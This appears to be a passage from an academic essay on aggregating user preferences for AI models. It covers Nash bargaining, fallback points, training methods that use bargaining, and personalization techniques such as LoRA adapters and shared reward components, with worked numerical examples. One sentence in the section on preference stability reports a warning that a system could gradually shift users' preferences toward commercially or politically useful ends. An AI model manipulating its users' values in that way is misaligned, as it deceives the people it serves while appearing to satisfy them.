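Basing an AI model's behavior on what people could get without an agreement favors those with more power. Suppose the fallback is the existing model, which gives doctors a utility of 6 and patients 2, or (6, 2). Doctors threaten to have its patient features removed if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower doctors' utility by 0.5 and patients' by 2, so the fallback becomes (5.5, 0). The Nash solution then moves from (7.57, 5.67) to (7.75, 5.25), and doctors gain without carrying out the threat. On this part of the frontier, a threat helps doctors whenever carrying it out would hurt patients more than 7/3 times as much as it would hurt doctors.

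The usual reply is that any realistic agreement has to reflect such facts, because a party won't accept less than it can get by walking away. This reply works for a hospital network deciding whether to join a shared system or buy its own, but less well for a developer setting a policy for users who can't negotiate or leave. The developer doesn't need the doctors' agreement, so it needs some other reason to reward them for their threat.

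There is a different objection to using the existing model as the fallback. In his 1950 paper, Arrow considered limiting society to changes that leave no one worse off than in the initial situation. He saw no reason to do so "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". Suppose the existing assistant is worth 9 to doctors and 1 to patients. The compromise would then leave doctors 2 worse off and patients 6 better off, so doctors would reject it. The Nash solution would be worth about 9.29 to doctors and 1.67 to patients, leaving patients nearly as badly served as before.

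Changing the existing model may disrupt people who have organized their work around it in ways that wouldn't affect a new user. This is a good argument for some protection, such as a slow transition. It doesn't justify using the existing model forever as the baseline for measuring everyone's gains, especially if the model favors doctors only because its developer happened to hire them as annotators.

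The developer could pick a fairer fallback, such as the coin toss, but doctors would prefer the existing model and patients would prefer the coin toss. The groups would then disagree about the fallback instead of the policy. If they bargain over it, they need another fallback for that negotiation. If the developer chooses the fallback, it makes the most important distributive choice before the bargaining starts.

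Bargaining also doesn't protect people who aren't parties to it. An assistant's answers can affect a patient's family, or people who will start using it next year. Doctors and patients may agree on a policy that helps both groups but harms these other people, and the agreement would still count as efficient because only the parties' interests are considered. Representatives could speak for absent people, but someone has to appoint them and decide how much weight they get. If every representative also has a veto, adding more of them makes agreement harder to reach.

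### Choosing the fallback and the outcome together

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, tried to avoid a separate decision about the fallback. He imagined two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and have to agree on rules for cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, and nobody can say in advance how they will behave. Users of a widely deployed AI system may be in a similar position.

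Vartiainen starts with only the set of feasible utilities. His method selects two outcomes at once, a solution s and a reference point r, by maximizing

(s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂)

over all feasible pairs in which s is at least as good as r for both parties. Given r, the outcome s is the ordinary Nash solution. Given s, the reference point r makes the parties' combined gains as large as possible when measured by the product.

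He proved that this is the only method that meets versions of Nash's four conditions adapted to pairs of outcomes. The proof resembles Nash's. It shifts and rescales each party's utilities so that s becomes (1, 1) and r becomes (−1, −1), and the feasible set then fits inside a rectangle that is symmetric between the parties. Symmetry and efficiency determine the answer for the rectangle, and the adapted contraction consistency condition implies the same answer for the feasible set.

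Suppose the feasible set for doctors and patients consists of the earlier frontier and everything between it and (0, 0). Vartiainen's method gives (0, 0) as the reference point and (7, 7) as the solution. The existing model, at (6, 2), lies inside the set, so it has no special influence, which answers Arrow's objection to the status quo.

The reference point can never lie inside the feasible set, though, so very bad outcomes can affect the solution. Suppose the developer could also build a model that gives patients dangerous advice, worth 1 to doctors and −10 to patients. Even though nobody proposes to release it, the reference point moves to (1, −10) and the solution to about (7.64, 5.5). Patients end up worse off because the developer could build a model that would hurt them. The developer could exclude such policies, but it would then have to decide which ones are too bad to count.

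Vartiainen also discusses earlier work by Conley, McLean and Wilkie, who argued that a reference point is the key difference between bargaining theory and social choice theory. They found that many methods of selecting a reference point are compatible with the same conditions on the solution but lead to different outcomes. Vartiainen's conditions single out one method, but only for two parties. Someone who dislikes that method's sensitivity to terrible options can reasonably reject the conditions.

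### Bargaining in model training

Several recent training methods use bargaining or negotiation, but in most of them the parties aren't people.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies the setting closest to the one described so far. Its method produces one policy for all parties, which can be individuals or groups of stakeholders. It learns a reward function for each party from that party's own comparisons, then maximizes the product of the parties' rewards. To allow for limited data, it scores each policy under the least favorable rewards that are still plausible.

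In one example, half the population assigns options A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three options, so the developer might end up with A or C. With a separate reward function for each half, maximizing the product of their rewards selects B, which gives both halves ½.

Zhong and colleagues set the fallback implicitly, through a constant they add to every reward. The constant cancels out when someone compares two responses, so the designer has to choose it without help from the comparison data. That choice can change which policy wins. Suppose two policies are worth (1, 9) and (4, 4) to two people. The products are 9 and 16, so the second policy ranks higher. If the constant adds 10 to every value, the products become 209 and 196, and the first ranks higher.

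The constant must also be large enough to make every policy's value positive for every party. Nobody can then rank the zero point above a policy, so vetoes are ruled out by assumption. The main results are mathematical guarantees that the chosen policy gets close to the best one as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that people report honestly and that the list of parties is given.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having two copies of it negotiate. The copies had opposed personas, such as one focused on minimizing costs and another on maximizing quality. They discussed dilemmas from a set of 1,100, for up to seven turns each. If a judge model found that they had agreed on a concrete plan, the result was scored separately from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence,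 power and vitality. Failed negotiations scored 0.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. With random sampling, a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's conflict resolutions to the original model's in 63% of the comparisons with a consistent verdict, and to those of a model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation in 73%. When the judge compared answers to open-ended questions by the standard of Collective Agency, it preferred the model trained without negotiation about 60% of the time.

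The personas share one score, so the 0 they get for failing to agree isn't a disagreement point in Nash's sense, which requires separate payoffs. Because they always do worse by failing to agree, training never rewards a persona for refusing a bad deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and they didn't measure how well the results satisfied each persona.

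In other methods, the bargaining parties are training objectives such as accuracy and brevity. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes an approach that Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022. At each training step, the objectives bargain over a small change to the model's parameters, with no change as the fallback. If the steps are small enough and the measurements are exact, every objective should benefit from every step.

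Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared Nash bargaining with eight other methods for training language models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems. On two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under eight of the nine methods, including Nash bargaining. On a small Qwen3 model, only a simple weighted sum showed this kind of interference between objectives. So bargaining at each step doesn't reliably protect every objective over a whole training run, and the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of method.

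*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) proposes a general optimizer that derives its fallback from training. The objectives first compete until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can improve its own result by changing only the variables it controls. Their losses at equilibrium become the disagreement point, and a second phase maximizes the product of their improvements over it. An objective that does well in the competition therefore starts the bargaining from a stronger position. That advantage may be harmless among training objectives, but it would be much harder to defend among people.

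Some papers use the language of bargaining even more loosely. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as agents in a "negotiation", but it has no disagreement point, the outcome they would fall back on if they failed to agree. The method lets one objective get worse for a time if the others gain enough, which a fixed fallback would sometimes rule out. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the method received an average score of 7.49 from an AI judge for helpfulness and harmlessness, while the alternatives received at most 7.13.

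In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a Nash-style product to divide the reward for a response among its sentences. They say they chose it because it divides the reward smoothly and symmetrically, "not for its game-theoretic interpretation".

Some bargaining methods treat objectives or sentences as the parties to a deal, but only people can reject a bad deal or leave. These methods may train better models, but a developer can't learn from their success how to settle disagreements between users.

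### Nash learning is a different method

Nash learning from human feedback uses John Nash's concept of equilibrium in a game, not his bargaining solution. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a contest between two policies for the same language model. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer that response to the other one. The method looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff against any opponent. People's preferences enter only as pooled percentages. Unlike Nash bargaining, the method needs no disagreement point and doesn't measure anyone's gain.

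Suppose 60% of users are patients and 40% are doctors, with the same utilities as before. The patients' policy beats each of the other two 60% to 40%, so Nash learning always chooses it, and doctors get 0. Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of (0, 0) still chooses the compromise, even if each group's weight in the product matches its share of users. It does so as long as neither group has more than 70% of the weight.

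Nash learning handles cycles by randomizing. For the original three users, it gives the same result as the maximal lottery described earlier. If there are no ties, it chooses only from the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside the set by majority.

Shi and colleagues also considered other payoff functions based on the share of people who prefer a response. The method always picks a response that beats every other by majority if and only if the payoff for majority support is at least as high as for an even split, and the payoff for minority support is lower than for an even split. The size of the payoff doesn't otherwise matter, so a 51% majority can prevail as completely as a 90% one. They also proved that no smooth payoff that developers could learn from preference data guarantees that the model's responses will match a chosen distribution, such as one that reflects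 how preferences vary across the population.

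## A separate model for each person: when nothing is left to aggregate

When doctors and patients had to share one assistant, the compromise gave each group a utility of 7. If they can have separate models, each group gets its own policy and a utility of 10. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select this outcome whichever of the five fallbacks applies, and so does maximizing the sum of the groups' utilities, so nobody has to choose a fallback or compare one group's gain with the other's.

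Personalization extends this idea by fitting a model's behavior to each user, through training, a stored profile or context, instead of fitting one behavior to everyone. The argument that this leaves nothing to aggregate is logically valid, so any doubts must be about its premises.

### Lists of models

Suppose a developer has n users. A social option is then a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁ is user 1's model, a₂ is user 2's, and so on. The argument assumes that each user's utility depends only on their own entry,

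uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = vᵢ(aᵢ),

and that every combination of models is feasible. Let aᵢ* be the model that user i likes best. For any other list (b₁, …, bₙ), vᵢ(aᵢ*) is at least as high as vᵢ(bᵢ) for every user, so nobody prefers that list to the list of favorites.

For the three users of the medical assistant, the list of favorites is (A, B, C), one of 27 possible lists. Selecting it requires strong Pareto, which ranks x above y if somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, and so puts (A, B, C) above all 26 other lists. Weak Pareto ranks x above y only if everyone strictly prefers x, so it puts (A, B, C) above only the 8 lists in which nobody gets their favorite. For example, it doesn't rank (A, B, C) against (A, B, A), because users 1 and 2 are indifferent between them. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) defines both conditions.

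The developer only has to know each user's favorite. Users have no reason to lie, since a false report would change only their own model.

### Dividing the question

People can sometimes get a similar benefit by splitting up a question they had treated as one. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. While they consider only how much of it each will get, one person's gain is the other's loss, and the Nash solution gives each of them half. They then learn that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. London and Mohseni call this value refinement, which means describing an option in more detail and working out how much each version is worth.

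In their model, the parties first bargain over a single number x, the arborist's share of everything. After refinement they bargain over two numbers, the arborist's shares of the seeds and of the rind, and the baker gets the rest of each. How much this helps depends on how differently they value the seeds and the rind. The table assumes that utility is proportional to the share received and that both get 0 if they fail to agree.

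| Arborist's weight on seeds | Baker's weight on seeds | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 75% | 75% | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 75% | 25% | (3/4, 3/4) |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 1) |

Each party can get everything it wants if their weights are completely opposed, but if the weights are the same, one party still gains only what the other loses, however things are divided.

London and Mohseni also give a general theorem that both parties should expect to gain from refinement if they start in symmetric positions and might turn out to weigh the parts differently. Their proof assumes that a party's Nash payoff never falls when the set of possible deals grows, but Kalai and Smorodinsky showed by example that this is false in general. The outcomes in the table don't depend on this assumption because they can be calculated directly.

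Separate models divide a question in the same way. "How should the assistant behave?" becomes "How should it behave for doctors?" and "How should it behave for patients?" If each group cares only about its own assistant, each puts all its weight on a different question and both get their ideal. If each group puts a quarter of its weight on the other group's assistant, and wants its own policy there too, the Nash bargaining solution gives each group only three-quarters of its ideal.

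### What users still share

The argument assumes that a model's output matters only to its user. But a doctor's AI assistant may draft a discharge letter that a patient has to follow, so the patient is also affected by the doctor's model. Some people also have opinions about what other people's assistants should say, even when they will never read the output.

Limited resources are another problem. Suppose a clinic runs separate assistants for users 1 and 2 and can afford to upgrade only one of them. Each user wants the upgrade and doesn't care what the other has. The list of favorites, (upgraded, upgraded), is too expensive. Strong Pareto rules out (basic, basic), but it doesn't rank (upgraded, basic) against (basic, upgraded).

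The users could bargain over the upgrade, with each getting a basic model if they can't agree. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a fair coin toss would decide who gets the upgrade, even if user 1 were seriously ill and needed it far more. A clinic that wants to put sick users first therefore has to make the interpersonal comparison of needs itself.

Majority voting cycles again when the clinic can divide a budget among three users. Suppose the clinic has 100 hours of computing time to share, and each user wants as many as possible for their own assistant.

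| Division | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Users 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, users 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and users 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each user cares only about their own model.

Training can also connect users who seem to have separate models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a "participation alignment externality", which measures how much user m gains or loses when a developer includes user n's data in training. In the paper's framework, this is the sum of the changes that n's data cause in the model's effects, each weighted by how much m cares about that effect. Suppose user 1's data make a model 0.3 units franker and 0.1 units less cautious. Someone who values a unit of caution twice as much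 as a unit of frankness gains 0.1, while someone who values it four times as much loses 0.1. The paper defines the externality for one model trained on everybody's data, but it can also arise with personalized models built on a shared base, where user 1's data also affect users 2 and 3.

### Ranking every list

Even if all the premises hold, the list of everyone's favorites is only the best list. Arrow asked for a ranking of all the options, which also requires deciding which of two imperfect lists is better. Le Breton and Weymark survey what happens to his theorem when each option is a list of private goods and people care only about their own. The impossibility mostly remains, even though these assumptions rule out many preference profiles.

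To see why, suppose the three users have a fourth policy, D, which makes 64 lists. No user has the same policy in any two of the lists (A, A, A), (B, B, B) and (C, C, C), so each user could rank the three lists in any order. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these three lists on their own, and any rule that meets the other conditions has a dictator over them. The same is true of (B, B, B), (C, C, C) and (D, A, A). Both sets contain (B, B, B) and (C, C, C), and two people can't both dictate the ranking of the same pair, so both sets must have the same dictator. Repeating this argument with other overlapping sets shows that this person dictates the ranking of every pair of lists in which every user's policy differs. A further step covers pairs in which some users have the same policy in both lists.

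The survey reports a similar result for ordinary goods that people can divide, such as food and fuel, with one exception. The economist Kim Border found a rule without a dictator for dividing such goods between two people. Person 2 decides the ranking of all divisions that give both people something. Divisions that leave person 2 with nothing rank lower, and those that leave only person 1 with nothing rank lower still. Person 2 can therefore be overruled, but only when somebody gets nothing. This rule also fails to identify a best division of a fixed supply, because person 2 always gains by taking a little more, until person 1 has nothing left and the division ranks lower. If everybody must get something, person 2 is a full dictator.

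A dictator over lists of models may do no harm, though. Suppose the ranking follows user 1's preferences, with user 2 breaking ties and user 3 breaking any that remain. The list that gives everyone their favorite model still comes first, because user 1 is indifferent to which models the others get. User 1's power matters only when that list is unavailable, such as when there is only one upgrade to give away, which always goes to user 1.

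### Choosing without a full ranking

Arrow's theorem also has a version about choices, in which a rule selects one or more options from each menu. Le Breton and Weymark explain that this version requires consistency between menus instead of a ranking. If a menu shrinks and some of the options the group chose are still available, the group must choose exactly those. The choice must also depend only on preferences about options on the menu.

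Giving each user their favorite satisfies both requirements, respects strong Pareto and treats all users alike, as long as every menu lets each user choose separately. Withdrawing a policy from user 3's options changes only user 3's entry, and only if that policy was user 3's favorite. The impossibility returns if a menu can consist of any two or three lists, such as "everyone gets A, everyone gets B, or everyone gets C", but a developer who can always offer separate models never has to choose from such a menu.

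Personalization therefore avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping the requirement of a social ordering, under which the group must be able to compare any two lists. Assuming that people care only about their own models also relaxes the unrestricted domain condition, but the results on private goods show that this alone isn't enough to avoid the theorem.

Choosing can be easier than ranking even when people share resources. Suppose a developer has fixed amounts of computing time and storage, gives every user an equal share of both, and lets them trade at market prices. Le Breton and Weymark show that, under standard economic assumptions about preferences, the resulting choices satisfy all the conditions in Arrow's theorem about choices and treat everyone alike. They point out that the consistency requirement never applies here. An efficient division uses up everything, so a division chosen when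 resources are plentiful is never possible when there is less to share. The method needs resources that people can divide and trade, so a developer can't use it to decide who should get a single upgrade.

### Two arguments from impossibility to personalization

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws policy conclusions from Arrow's theorem and from Sen's theorem about private matters. Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for combining annotators' judgments, so developers should publish the rule they use or agree on a common one. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 has the most first places, but response 1 beats it by 55% to 45% once response 3 is eliminated. (The paper reports these two results the wrong way round.) The recommendation is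 sensible, because every rule gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions and users may want to know which one.

Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that a single model trained by democratic methods can't respect every user's private preferences, for example about which stereotypes it should avoid. Mishra therefore argues that developers should build several models, each "narrowly aligned" to a particular group of users.

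Sen's theorem gives this recommendation less support than it seems to. The conflict Sen described arises because people care about one another's private choices, and giving them separate models doesn't stop them from caring. Mishra's illustration also doesn't contain the conflict. It has two annotators, A and B, and three possible statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives one annotator the right to decide between statements 1 and 3, and B the right to decide between 2 and 3. Statement 2 satisfies both rights, and no other statement is better for both annotators.

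A model for a group also has to combine the preferences of the group's members. If users 1, 2 and 3 are all patients, a model for patients faces the same cycle as a model for everyone. Smaller groups may agree more, but only a group of one is sure to have a single ranking.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalizing models to each individual, mainly because training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% want more caveats, training will favor directness, and the model will suit the 40% badly. Considering more preferences leaves more users in the minority on at least one. If users also split 60–40 on formality and on length, and the three preferences are independent, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three.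 Gârbacea adds that annotators are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so the majority among annotators may not be a majority among users.

She cites Arrow's theorem as a reason why nobody can pool preferences without making value choices, but concedes that its formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to RLHF. She keeps the broader claim that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral between values. That is true, but it doesn't favor personalization over pooling, because a developer who decides which behaviors users can adjust, and what every model does before anyone adjusts it, is making value choices too. Her conclusion nevertheless refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which is more than she can claim after that concession. The Nash solution is a principled way to aggregate preferences, even if one disagrees with its principles.

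Gârbacea's case for personalization is stronger where it doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem. She calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement", because people with minority preferences get a better model and nobody else gets a worse one. This is the same argument as the one about lists of models, and it depends on the same premises. They are most plausible for features such as tone, length and technical depth, where one user's settings rarely affect anyone else. She would not personalize behavior that affects other people.

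She also answers the objection that separate models would cost too much. One system she cites can serve thousands of small add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. This makes the shared budget less of a problem for minor adjustments, but not when users all want a larger model or more computing time.

Another objection is that pooled models already satisfy most of their users. Gârbacea replies that these users have never tried a personalized model, so they can't know what they are missing. This is a fair reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't show how much better a personalized model would be.

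### Whether the user's preferences are the right guide

The list of favorites is best by the users' own standards, so the developer has to know those standards, and they have to be worth following. The standards are hard to learn because, as Halpern and colleagues note, only a small subset of people give feedback.

Users may not know what they want either. Suppose a user values an answer with warnings at 4. They think the warnings are equally likely to interrupt every paragraph, which they value at 2, or to be collected at the end, which they value at 6. If they distinguish the two versions before choosing, they can ask for the one they value at 6. London and Mohseni proved that refining one's best option in this way has positive expected value if it takes no effort, if the option's value isn't expected to rise or fall on average, and if its versions might differ in value. A model fitted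 to the user's first answer would miss this gain. Follow-up questions would help, until they take more effort than the improvement is worth.

Gârbacea considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to train on. She replies that some preferences, such as how technical an explanation should be, are fairly stable, while others, such as how much detail someone wants in an emergency, should vary with the situation. A good system would treat the two kinds differently. This reply answers the objection for preferences that change for the user's own reasons.

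Preferences that the model itself changes are harder to deal with. Gârbacea warns that a system could gradually shift what its users want towards whatever is commercially or politically useful, and then appear to be serving their wishes. A system with no such aim could still make people so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them. Refusing to personalize wouldn't leave people's preferences untouched, because, as she points out, shared models influence people too. In one study she cites, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of a language model.

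This creates a problem for the formal argument, which treats each user's utility function vᵢ as fixed before the developer assigns the models. Suppose user 1 now prefers policy A to policy B but would come to prefer B after a year of using it. By then, user 1 would prefer whichever policy the developer had assigned, so the Pareto condition can't choose between A and B until somebody decides whether the present or the later preferences should count.

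## How models are personalized, and where pooling returns

The argument for separate models depends on developers being able to fit a model to one person, but hardly anyone supplies enough data for that. A reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and few users would answer more than a few dozen questions. Practical methods therefore start from something built with other people's data and adjust it for the user. Whatever the adjustment doesn't change still reflects other people's preferences.

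### A history in the prompt

The simplest method leaves the model as it is and adds text about the user to each request. The text can be a description of the user, a list of stated preferences, or examples of what the user has written or approved. A user's history soon grows too long to include in full, so *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) uses a search program to select from it. The program turns the new request into a query, finds the closest items in the history, and adds them to the prompt. If user 3 has often asked the medical assistant for a referral to a doctor, the search finds those exchanges and the model follows the pattern. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simple search programs match keywords and can miss what the user needs.

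All the personal data here come from the user, but the model that reads them has already been trained on pooled feedback. In Halpern and colleagues' idealized theory, this training multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(βr(y)), where r is the pooled reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model first gives policies A, B and C equal probabilities, β is 1, and C's pooled reward is 4 points below the others'. Training then cuts C's probability from a third to about 0.9%. If the developer draws 30 responses and lets user 3 pick one, C has only a 24% chance of being among them.

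A good prompt can make C likely again if the model can still tell when C is appropriate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can. If developers train a predictor with fixed weights on different kinds of error, it may stop distinguishing cases that matter little under those weights, and a user with other priorities can't recover the distinction afterwards. Gans's remedy is to train without preferences and apply them later. This result depends on conditions that don't always hold, and it can reverse if users find it too hard to apply their own preferences to a model trained without any.

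### A small adapter for each user

A developer can also change the model's weights for each user. A full copy of an 11-billion-parameter model takes 45 GB, as Salemi and Zamani point out in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, so developers use small add-ons instead. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W₀, learns two thin matrices P and Q, and adds their product:

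W = W₀ + PQ.

One such adapter takes 55 MB, so adapters for a million users would take 55 TB. Each adapter is trained on the user's past inputs and outputs and learns to reproduce the outputs.

Only part of what an adapter learns is specific to its user. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained adapters separately for many users and looked for directions of change the adapters shared. They found 32 directions in one group of users, 0.8% of all possible directions, that captured between 54% and 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Adapters trained on randomly grouped data also shared a good deal, so part of the overlap comes from the task, but directions from real users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more.

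Their own method, LINEUP, learns 32 adapter components from earlier users. For each request, it uses the new user's history and the question to select four components, then applies a correction controlled by eight numbers. It trains only those eight numbers for the new user, and they take up 16 bytes. A private adapter in the same comparison had 4.19 million trained numbers. The table gives results on three tasks from the LaMP benchmark.

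| | Movie tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Headlines, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 3.2% | 35.5% | 0.137 |
| Trained on other users | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.186 |
| The same, with the user's history in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.198 |
| The same, with a private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.216 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.222 |

Training on other people's data accounts for most of the improvement on the first two tasks. That gain would probably be smaller today, because the base model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and newer models need less help with simple tasks. But the best result in every column also relies on components learned from other people, and the user's own data mattered mainly for choosing among those components. On movie tags, LINEUP still reached 63.9% accuracy when the researchers skipped training the eight numbers, but it fell to 49.7%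 when they instead left out the correction and chose the candidate components at random.

### Personal weights on shared rewards

Other methods personalize the reward model and use it to choose or steer the language model's responses. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), one network encodes a user's past choices as a vector, and a second network scores a response using that vector and the prompt. A new user's choices change only the vector, so the system can represent only the kinds of differences between people that it learned from earlier users' data.

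Shenfeld and colleagues use a simpler structure, in which user i's reward is a weighted sum of shared components:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y).

The developer first collects comparisons from many users, recording who made each one, and fits the components φ and every user's weights λ together. The components then stay fixed, and a new user's answers to 10 to 20 questions determine only that user's weights. For these questions, the method selects the pairs of responses where its prediction is least certain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses the same division between many shared parameters and a short personal vector. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies this division to adapters for reward models, writing each adapter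 as a shared matrix times a personal matrix.

Sharing components is different from averaging preferences. Suppose one component scores the policies exactly as user 1 does and another scores them exactly as user 2 does. Users 1 and 2 can each put all their weight on their own component, so sharing doesn't distort their preferences. User 3, who arrives later and ranks the policies CAB, is harder to represent with these two components.

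| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Weights of −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer in full | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| B, answer with warnings | 2.5 | 3 | −5.5 |
| C, decline | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Both components score B above C, so no mixture with positive weights can put C first. User 3 can get A at best, and only if the first component has more than 80% of the weight. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, which solve the problem here, as the last column shows. *LoRe* (2025) requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, so a new user's weights can't reverse a ranking that all the components share. A developer can add more components, but each one needs data from people who have the preference it is meant to capture.

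New users also inherit a starting point. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts everyone from the same weights, then adjusts them in one or a few small steps to fit the user's own answers. It finds the starting weights by adapting the model to each training user with a tenth of that person's data, testing it on the rest, and changing the starting weights so that the adapted models do better. This makes learning faster on average, but it helps typical newcomers most. In a simplified example, suppose the starting point counts as ten earlier answers, eight of them in favor of short responses. A newcomer who likes short responses gets them immediately, while one who always picks the long response has to answer seven questions before the model predicts that they prefer long ones.

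### Three users and two models

Clustering is a compromise that takes fewer resources. The developer sorts users into groups and fits one model to each group, so a user's data affect both which group they join and the model that everyone else in it gets. *CARD* (2026) adapts models to clusters of users, then uses a reward to guide each response as the model generates it. PAL falls between clustering and shared components because it describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

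Suppose the developer of the medical assistant can afford two models for the three users, whose utilities are the same as before, and each user picks the one they prefer.

| Policies offered | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Nash product with d = (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 22.5 |

Somebody always has to accept their second choice. A majority vote between any two rows ends in a tie, because one user gains, another loses and the third is indifferent. The Nash product is highest for offering B and C, since user 1 gives up the least. But if user 1 had a fallback worth 2, their gain would be 1 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the third, and the products would be 6, 6 and 4.5. The developer would then keep A and have to choose between users 2 and 3. So even with two models for three people, the developer needs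 cardinal utilities and a disagreement point, or some other way of deciding who gets their second choice.

A clustering algorithm makes this decision implicitly. If it groups users 1 and 2 and fits a pooled reward model to their comparisons, B wins and user 1 gets a second choice. Grouping users 1 and 3 selects A, which is user 3's second choice, and grouping users 2 and 3 selects C, which is user 2's second choice. The users' rankings don't show which grouping is best. Any two users disagree about exactly two of the three pairs of policies, so an algorithm that groups people by how often they agree has to break a tie.

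Condorcet's cycle can return too. Suppose four more users want a fourth policy, D, which users 1, 2 and 3 rank last. A majority then prefers any pair of policies that includes D to any pair that doesn't, so one model follows D. The four are indifferent about the other model, since they won't use it, and the majority votes of users 1, 2 and 3 again form a cycle over A, B and C.

### How much users gain

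Gârbacea writes that personalized models beat non-personalized ones by 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark, citing the paper that introduced it. In that paper, Salemi and colleagues report average gains of 23.5% for a small model fine-tuned with users' histories and 12.2% for a larger one without fine-tuning. Both models belong to the FlanT5 family, from 2022. *LongLaMP* (2024), a later benchmark for longer texts, reports an average gain of 30.21% on one measure of word overlap.

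These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they measure how well a model imitates a user, whereas the argument for personalization depends on whether users like the answers they get. LaMP's tasks include predicting which paper a researcher will cite and writing a headline or email subject like the user's own. Some of the gain also isn't personal. For email subjects, the fine-tuned model scored 0.379 without any examples, 0.473 with a random item from anybody's history, and 0.587 with the user's own examples, so nearly half of the improvement came from seeing any example at all.

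Salemi and Zamani compared methods on the same benchmark with an 11-billion-parameter model. Adding users' histories to the prompt improved results by 14.92% on average, private adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%. Adapters usually helped more when users had longer histories. Sui and colleagues got much better results from private adapters, perhaps because theirs started from a model already trained on other users' data. On one of the two measures, though, a private adapter trained on a single past item still categorized news no better than the unpersonalized model. LINEUP did slightly better with the same item because it could use its shared components.

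The evidence on preferences between responses is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. They used the first 15 choices to learn each person's weights and the other 15 to compare a personalized answer with GPT-4o's default. The volunteers chose the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In larger tests with simulated users, the method won 77% of comparisons with the initial model after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. VPL stopped improving at 80%. A separate reward model for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match Shenfeld's method.

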